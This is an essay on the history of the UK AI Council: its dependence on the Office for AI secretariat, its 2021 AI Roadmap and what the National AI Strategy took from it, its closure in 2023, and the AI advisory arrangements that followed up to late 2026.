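The UK government gave the Office a part in almost every stage of the Council's work. The Office and the chair regularly reviewed the membership to make sure that members were engaged and had the right expertise. The Office also advised the Council on its annual priorities and on which working groups to form. Working group members had to keep the Office informed as they worked, including about their likely findings, so that the government would be ready to respond. Members could not disclose papers until the secretariat had released them. A member asked by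 a journalist to speak for the Council was supposed to ask the secretariat for advice first.

The Council still made the formal decisions. Members agreed the priorities and led the working groups, and the chair was supposed to meet the two secretaries of state every year. But part-time members were poorly placed to rewrite a plan that full-time officials had prepared. Fourteen members and fourteen officials attended the June 2020 meeting, and ten of the officials came from the Office for AI.

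Telling officials about a recommendation early makes sense because they know which decisions are still open, and a recommendation that arrives after ministers have decided is mostly wasted. But officials can then talk members out of an awkward recommendation before anyone else hears of it. The minutes contain no example of this, but the Office wrote them and probably would not have recorded one.

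The Council's main protection was its right to a reply from departments at its next meeting. But members mostly commented on what officials had presented that day, so departments had little to reply to formally. The AI Roadmap of January 2021, which made 16 recommendations, was a clear exception.

### An election and a research strategy

The Council held its second meeting on 5 December 2019, a week before a general election. Because civil servants face restrictions on their work during election campaigns, officials could only listen and take notes, and the Council made the meeting informal. Members ran workshops for their three working groups, on data, skills and the stories people tell about AI. The skills group discussed online training for people already in work, and whether the apprenticeship levy, a charge on large employers that pays for training, could cover AI skills.

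The members evidently didn't need officials to have a useful discussion. But according to the AI Council, the secretariat could not formally rejoin the working groups until January, and the next formal meeting was in March. The restrictions applied to the civil servants, not the members, so a council with its own staff could have carried on as usual. The delay was short, but it came when the groups were just starting.

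In June 2020, BEIS was preparing a research and development strategy, and the Office for AI had already submitted feedback on it "on behalf of the AI Council". The Council did not record whether its members had seen or approved the feedback, though they may have done so by email. If they hadn't, the Office had spoken for the government's independent advisers without their approval.

In response, members agreed that the Council needed its own vision to inform this strategy and others. Later that afternoon, when the chair raised a Commons inquiry into a proposed funding agency for high-risk research, they chose to reply as individuals and save their collective effort for the vision. When they discussed economic recovery from the pandemic, they decided to add a "Roadmap" setting out what the vision would require.

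The minutes record no complaint about the Office's submission, and its significance is easily overstated. The Council was nine months into its work and had no agreed position on research for the Office to pass on. The officials supplied one themselves, and the members then began to work out their own.

Before members had written any of the Roadmap, officials commented on how the government might receive it, pointing to the government's priorities of jobs and growth, inequality, and "levelling up" (its programme for poorer regions). This advice was useful for getting ministers to read the Roadmap, but it also meant that officials influenced how the Council presented its case.

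### The Roadmap and its reception

Members wrote the Roadmap after more than 50 meetings with people in the AI community. The business secretary, Alok Sharma, came to their December 2020 meeting and thanked them for it. According to the AI Council, the chair told members at that meeting that the Roadmap was already influencing policy, a few weeks before publication. It could do so only because officials already knew what was in it. The early-findings rule was working as intended, but it makes the Council's influence harder to trace.

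The Council published the Roadmap on 6 January 2021. Its central request was a national AI strategy that would scale up investment "for a decade and beyond". At a meeting on 11 March, the culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, told Council members that the government would publish a national AI strategy that year. The Office for AI's deputy head for strategy presented the strategy's scope and emerging priorities at the same meeting.

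That was a quick but general answer to the main request. The AI Council (2021) minutes record no replies to the 16 individual recommendations in the Council's most important piece of work, either then or in September, when officials presented the nearly finished strategy. If departments replied in writing, the minutes do not mention it.

### The Lords' second attempt at coordination

The House of Lords Liaison Committee had also asked for a strategy, 19 days before the Roadmap came out, when it followed up the 2018 inquiry. UK Parliament's *No room for Government complacency on artificial intelligence says new Lords report* quotes the inquiry's former chair, Lord Clement-Jones, as saying there must be "more and better coordination, and it must start at the top". The Liaison Committee wanted a Cabinet committee to direct AI policy and, as its first task, to approve a five-year strategy that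 would consider whether the existing bodies and their remits were sufficient.

The Lords also told the government to make sure it was listening to the Council. DCMS's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (February 2021) pointed to the Roadmap and to the Office for AI, which as secretariat provided "join-up" between the Council and the National Data Strategy. Ministers promised in the covering letter to work with the Council to embed the Roadmap's recommendations, but later in the document the government was only considering them.

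DCMS and BEIS ministers shared responsibility for AI policy, while the Government Digital Service, which answered to a Cabinet Office minister, handled the use of AI within government. DCMS defended this approach to coordination, arguing that shared responsibility helped spread the benefits of AI across government. It didn't agree to a Cabinet committee, but said a future strategy would consider governance at that level.

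In May 2022, Clement-Jones told the Lords that the government had not agreed to create the committee, and that AI policy still needed a mechanism for coordination and compliance "at the highest level" (Hansard (2022)).

### What the strategy took from the Roadmap

The research recommendations did fairly well in the National AI Strategy of September 2021. The results were more mixed elsewhere, as three examples show.

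| Subject | The Roadmap's request | The strategy's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced skills | Scale up training and commit to it for ten years, including PhDs, master's degrees and high-level apprenticeships | Continue existing support for fellowships, PhDs, master's degrees and conversion courses |
| Diversity | Measure and closely track diversity, and use the data to decide where to invest | Continue existing programmes and highlight routes into AI jobs for a broader range of people |
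| Public scrutiny | Find ways for the public to examine automated decisions and have a say in them | Analyse algorithmic transparency within six months, with a view to a standard across government |

On skills, the government backed much the same kinds of training as the Council had, but mostly promised to continue rather than expand them. It did say it would seek to build on the £46 million Turing AI Fellowships.

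The government already had the beginnings of a benchmark for diversity. It reported that more than 40% of the first 1,200 or so students on the new conversion courses were women and a quarter were Black. It also cited research in which 53% of firms said none of their AI employees were female. The Council had proposed that such figures continue to be collected, but the government did not include a commitment to do this in its list of key actions.

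Public scrutiny is the closest match of the three, and the Council had also commented on a draft transparency standard. However, other bodies were working on transparency too. A government automation taskforce was already writing standards for algorithmic decisions in December 2020, and the Government Digital Service had promised the Lords to explore ways to make public bodies' use of algorithms more transparent. A transparency standard also lets people see how a public body uses an algorithm without giving them any say in it.

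It is difficult to credit the Council with particular measures because its own secretariat drafted the strategy. The same officials had attended its meetings, heard its findings early and advised it on what ministers would like. If a proposal appears in both documents, members may have persuaded officials, officials may have steered members, or both may have picked up an idea already common in the field.

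The UK government thanked the Council for its "central role in gathering evidence", a more modest role than shaping the policies. Wendy Hall, a member throughout, later said the strategy was developed with the Office for AI and that the Council advised. Clement-Jones called the strategy's objectives "absolutely spot on" and praised the Office and its outgoing director, Sana Khareghani.

The Council can more plausibly claim credit for the strategy's existence and its length. The government committed to a strategy soon after the Roadmap, and chose ten years when the Lords had suggested five. The differences between the two documents also support the Council's claim, because officials who had simply written the Roadmap they wanted would be unlikely to recommend a ten-year training programme and close tracking of diversity and then promise neither in the strategy.

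### How the Council ended

In the strategy, the government promised to "renew and strengthen" the Council's role so that it could guide delivery. Ministers closed the Council 21 months later.

The Council's position was already less certain when members saw the strategy on 9 September 2021. Officials told them that Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had also become National Technology Adviser. A new committee of ministers, the National Science and Technology Council, would drive the government's ambitions for science, with support from a new Office for Science and Technology Strategy. When members then discussed the Council's future, they noted these changes and the government's completion of the commitments in the 2018 Sector Deal, which had created the Council (AI Council).

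In 2023 the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took over the Council from BEIS and DCMS. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and ministers were turning their attention to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind such products. The government had earlier promised to strengthen the Council, but in its March white paper it promised instead to "review" the Council's role.

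On 26 April the head of the new Foundation Model Taskforce told AI Council members that it would have an initial £100 million. Members offered their support and asked to stay involved (AI Council, 2023). On 18 June the government named the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth as the Taskforce's chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) lists some of the steps he had agreed to take to address conflicts of interest, including selling holdings in companies that build foundation models.

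Three days later, the chair opened the Council's last meeting by announcing that members would not meet as a group again. Blake Bower, DSIT's director of digital and technology policy, explained that the department wanted a more flexible arrangement, in which individual experts would advise on AI and other technologies as needed. Council members would be invited to join. According to the Council's record, members asked for an arrangement that would provide "critical challenge", look ahead to new technology and include a range of backgrounds and viewpoints. Their concern about challenge was reasonable, because a group can challenge a department more easily than individuals can when the department decides whom to ask and when.

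The UK government gave its explanation on 7 July, saying that members' terms were coming to an end and that a wider group of advisers would complement the Taskforce. In October a junior minister, Paul Scully, added that the change would "expand the diversity of input", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). Scully did not name any Council members when asked whether the Taskforce included any.

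The expiry of members' terms explains very little. Members could normally serve two terms of up to three years each, so those who joined in 2019 had already passed the three-year mark but could have stayed until 2025. Adrian Joseph of BT and Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind attended their first meeting in March 2021, so their first terms still had months to run. The three-year limit applied to members, not to the Council, so ministers could have appointed new people.

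Ministers probably closed the Council because their priorities had changed. They had a new department and a well-funded taskforce, and were preparing an international summit on AI safety. They were still interested in advisory boards, and on 7 September the government announced one for the taskforce, by then renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. The board's members included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*. Its scope was narrower than the Council's, which had ranged from skills to health data.

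Hall made the most direct criticism, in evidence to a Lords committee that October. She said she could not tell whether the government had a functioning AI strategy, and that no independent board now advised it on AI. She wanted a new council, possibly with different members, "to hold the Government's feet to the fire" across the whole strategy (Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023)).

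Hall was defending a body she had proposed and sat on, and she acknowledged that UKRI was still funding a lot of good research. But another witness, Jeremy Silver of the innovation centre Digital Catapult, also found the government's approach somewhat fragmented. He said that officials who had been working with his organisation on other subjects had moved to the summit. Hall's proposal would have done much more than revive the old Council, which had no such power.

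### The Office for AI's fate and the advisers of 2026

The Office for AI outlived the Council it had served by about eight months. In February 2024 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, ended the Office's separate branding on the grounds that AI had become central to DSIT's wider work, UKAuthority reported. The Office became part of the department's AI Policy Directorate, according to the UK government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence*. Its officials therefore continued to make AI policy within the directorate.

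Neil Lawrence, another former member, criticised what followed, telling MPs in April 2026 that people with "supply-side interests", such as AI infrastructure providers, dominated the advice DSIT received (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). The Council had also included technology companies, but alongside a supermarket business, a broadcaster and people from the health service, who were more likely to think about using AI than selling it.

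The government broke up DSIT that summer. Science and innovation went to the business department and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, according to IoD's *After DSIT where does uk tech policy go from here*. Vallance chairs Prime Minister Andy Burnham's AI Taskforce and in that role reports directly to him. The Taskforce shares only its name with the 2023 one. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends Cabinet. Ollie Ilott is the Taskforce's senior official, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

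Burnham also inherited a personal adviser on AI, Jade Leung, who stepped back from the role at the end of September. She became vice-chair of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems, and security adviser to the Taskforce. The government said it would appoint a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course" (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

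On 30 November 2026 Burnham announced an AI Cabinet committee that he would chair, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The Lords had asked for such a committee almost six years earlier.

The AI Security Institute has a much more direct route to the prime minister than the Council had. It wrote to Burnham on 29 November, warning that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham read from the letter to a Commons committee the next day and said he would publish it that afternoon, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The Institute has its own researchers and can test the systems it advises on, but it is part of the prime minister's office. Hall called it the best institute of its kind in the world, but had wanted independent advisers on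 all AI policy, including skills and adoption by industry.
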